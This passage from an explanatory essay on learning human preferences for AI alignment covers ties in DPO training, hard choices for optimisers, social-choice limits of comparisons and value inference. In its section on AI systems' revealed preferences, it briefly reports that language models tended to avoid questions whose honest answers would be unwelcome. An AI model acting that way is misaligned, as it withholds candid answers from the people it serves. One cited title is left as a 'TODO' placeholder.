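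The result assumes that people with no preference choose at random each time, with equal odds. An indifferent annotator who always picks the response on the left, or repeats her first answer, would seem to have a stable preference. Letting people decline to choose would help, but Saravanan and colleagues put ties, refusals and inability to compare in a single category and don't try to separate indifference from indecision. All their data are also synthetic.

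### What training does with ties

Developers often discard comparisons that are too close. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses before applying DPO. Discarding them wastes annotators' work and removes evidence that some responses are about equally good. *TODO* (2024), which proposes another way to train on ties, also observes that the standard DPO loss can't handle them.

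Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with models that also allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a response wins only if it seems better by more than a threshold $\alpha$, which plays a similar role to the just-noticeable difference. For a gap of $d$, the response's probability of winning falls from $\sigma(d)$ to $\sigma(d - \alpha)$, and the probability that neither response wins becomes the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ at about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With a gap of 1, the better response then wins 48% of the time, the worse one wins 11%, and they tie 42%. They also try Davidson's 1970 model, which keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley-Terry.

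The researchers tested these models on translation and summarisation. For translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic score compared each one with a reference translation. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Performance fell when the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO and labelled the higher-scoring translation as the winner. Performance didn't fall when they labelled the pairs as ties and used either of the new models. Training on ties also kept the language model closer to its original behaviour, since a tie doesn't push it to make one response more likely relative to the other.

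The ties in this experiment came from automatic scores rather than from people who said they were indifferent. This kind of method also treats every tie as evidence that two rewards are close. That is right for an annotator who finds two summaries equally good, but it could be wrong for one who can't decide between a kind answer and a blunt one. If she is undecided in the way the student was about law and the clarinet, a small improvement to one answer wouldn't make her prefer it, but a system that maximises a single reward would switch to the improved answer.

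### Choices an optimiser can't recognise as hard

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that this difficulty has a more fundamental cause than the training data. Wang calls a choice hard when the chooser can't rank the options, even as equals, and argues that current AI agents can't identify such choices because they are optimisers.

An agent can combine its objectives into a weighted sum. A self-driving car's planner may combine safety, comfort and progress into one score and take the path that scores best. Because each option gets a single number, the agent will treat any two options as exactly equal or one as better. Alternatively, an agent can list the Pareto frontier, which is all the options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Two options between which someone can't decide will often both be on the frontier, but so will two points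 on an indifference curve and pairs where the choice is easy. Preventing a genocide and having a piece of cake can both be on it, because the cake does better on the objective of eating cake.

Wang's example from medicine is a simulation of how to allocate donated livers. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the longer transport adds risk and cost. One rule ranks patients for every liver by urgency minus a penalty for distance, which gives a definite order. The researchers compared hundreds of such rules, excluded those that did worse overall and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But once someone has set the penalty, the algorithm doesn't show which allocations would have been hard.

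According to Wang, an agent with this limitation may be untrustworthy or unreliable, and human supervision isn't enough in many settings. Wang explores combining several models into an ensemble as a remedy. The student's range of weights suggests how a similar approach could work. If utility functions with different weights rank two options differently, and still do after a small improvement to either option, the system could report that the choice is hard. The system would need a source for the right range of weights, and annotators who always have to pick a winner don't provide it directly.

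A system that recognised a hard choice would still have to decide how to handle it. People sometimes resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference. Wang thinks that AI agents could do this only if they could change their own objectives, and that the case for giving them this freedom is unclear. Picking at random seems fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

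### The same comparisons from people with different amounts at stake

Comparisons can also mislead when every annotator has a clear ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that two populations can give identical answers even though the response that is better on average differs between them.

Suppose that nobody in the first population cares whether they get response A or B, so half choose each. In the second population, 60% of people prefer A by 1.52 and the other 40% prefer B by 3.89. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the larger group choose A 82% of the time and those in the smaller group 2% of the time. The total share for A is

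$$0.6 \times 0.82 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.50.$$

Both populations are evenly split, but in the second, B is better by an average of about 0.65. Reversing the labels gives a third population with the same split in which A is better. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. (The average itself assumes that a gap of 1 means the same for everyone, which comparisons can't establish either.)

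With unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, and it makes the ranking depend on which alternatives are in the sample. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, so the model ranks A first. If we add a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B, A wins 60% of the time against each of the others. B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats its paraphrase, for an average of 70%. The model then ranks B first, even though 60% of people still prefer A to B.

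Halpern and colleagues also report a limit on methods that use one comparison per annotator. The share of the best possible average reward that any such method can guarantee in the worst case shrinks as people choose more reliably. This is because someone who always picks the response she likes better doesn't reveal how much better she likes it, whereas a noisy annotator gives some indication through how often she changes her answer.

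Asking annotators for slightly more information can help a great deal. Two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify how many people hold each set of preferences, under certain conditions on how preferences vary. Asking people to pick the best of three responses is enough too, under somewhat different conditions. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which developers could record without asking any more questions.

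### When the AI system is the one observed

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also applied revealed preference to AI systems themselves. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, they had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would probably be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles like the stamp collector's. The models always had to pick a task, so the experiment couldn't record indifference or indecision. Several models also strongly favoured a task because of whether it came first or second. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated this effect separately, which should keep it from being mistaken for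 a preference between the tasks themselves. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, and leave aside whether the models feel anything. Under that definition, their results are evidence of preferences, but they are no more evidence of experienced utility than the amnesiac's indifference between his toasters.

### More evidence, more inference or a different target

One response to these problems is to keep preferences as the target and collect better evidence about them. Besides repeating questions and offering the option to decline, a developer could ask people about choices they will never face. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) says such stated choices have the huge advantage of not being limited to those that occur naturally, and notes that health economists use them widely. A machine could therefore ask the woman what she would give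 up to avoid being ill. The paper also repeats the economist Charles Manski's warning that people may choose differently in reality if they have different information then.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her answer too, because speaking is also behaviour and a planner that ignores her wants could have produced the same words. The machine has to assume that she understands the question and answers honestly. That is much easier to accept than the assumption that $L$ is zero, though the dispute over the oil spill surveys shows that people may not have a settled answer to give.

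De Font-Reaulx suggests relying less on direct evidence and inferring some values from others. People value many things because of what they lead to. Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu, and a method that concluded she simply finds being vaccinated rewarding would see no point in protecting her from flu in any other way. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

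where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of some other outcome. If Miriam believes that the vaccine cuts her chance of flu from 10% to 4%, it is worth 0.06 times the harm she expects from flu. If she gets it at a cost of 5 and has no other reason to, she must expect a harm of at least 83.

An observer can then apply this figure to a new disease with the same symptoms, which she has never had a chance to avoid. This is how de Font-Reaulx can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. If the illness in the prevention example would stop the woman from seeing her friends and doing her job, and her choices show that she values both, a machine could reasonably dismiss the possibility that $L$ is 0.

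The method works less well for things people value for their own sake. Nothing else the woman in Ohio wants depends on the coast of Alaska, so her other values may not be enough to infer how much she cares about it. The method also assumes that people's values fit together rationally, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, it isn't obvious whether a machine should help him smoke.

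Some researchers would give up preferences as the target. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering mixes what people care about with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and omits their reasons. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours seems to prefer it, whether or not she would endorse this on reflection. Economists have tried to correct for this by counting only well-informed choices or excluding those made under addiction. The paper argues that deciding what counts as well informed already requires a view about what is good for people. It adds that the possible comparisons are endless, so even choosing which to ask about requires some idea of what people value.

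Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They chose papers that cited any of four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback, so their sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences and may not represent the whole field.

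Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which would represent what people care about along with their reasons and the social norms involved. An assistant with such a model might infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It would probably help most where people's choices conflict with what they care about, as with scrolling. Knowing what the woman means by health could also help a machine choose between treatments for her. The machine would still have to find out, from her or from people like her, whether avoiding the illness is worth a cost of 50.
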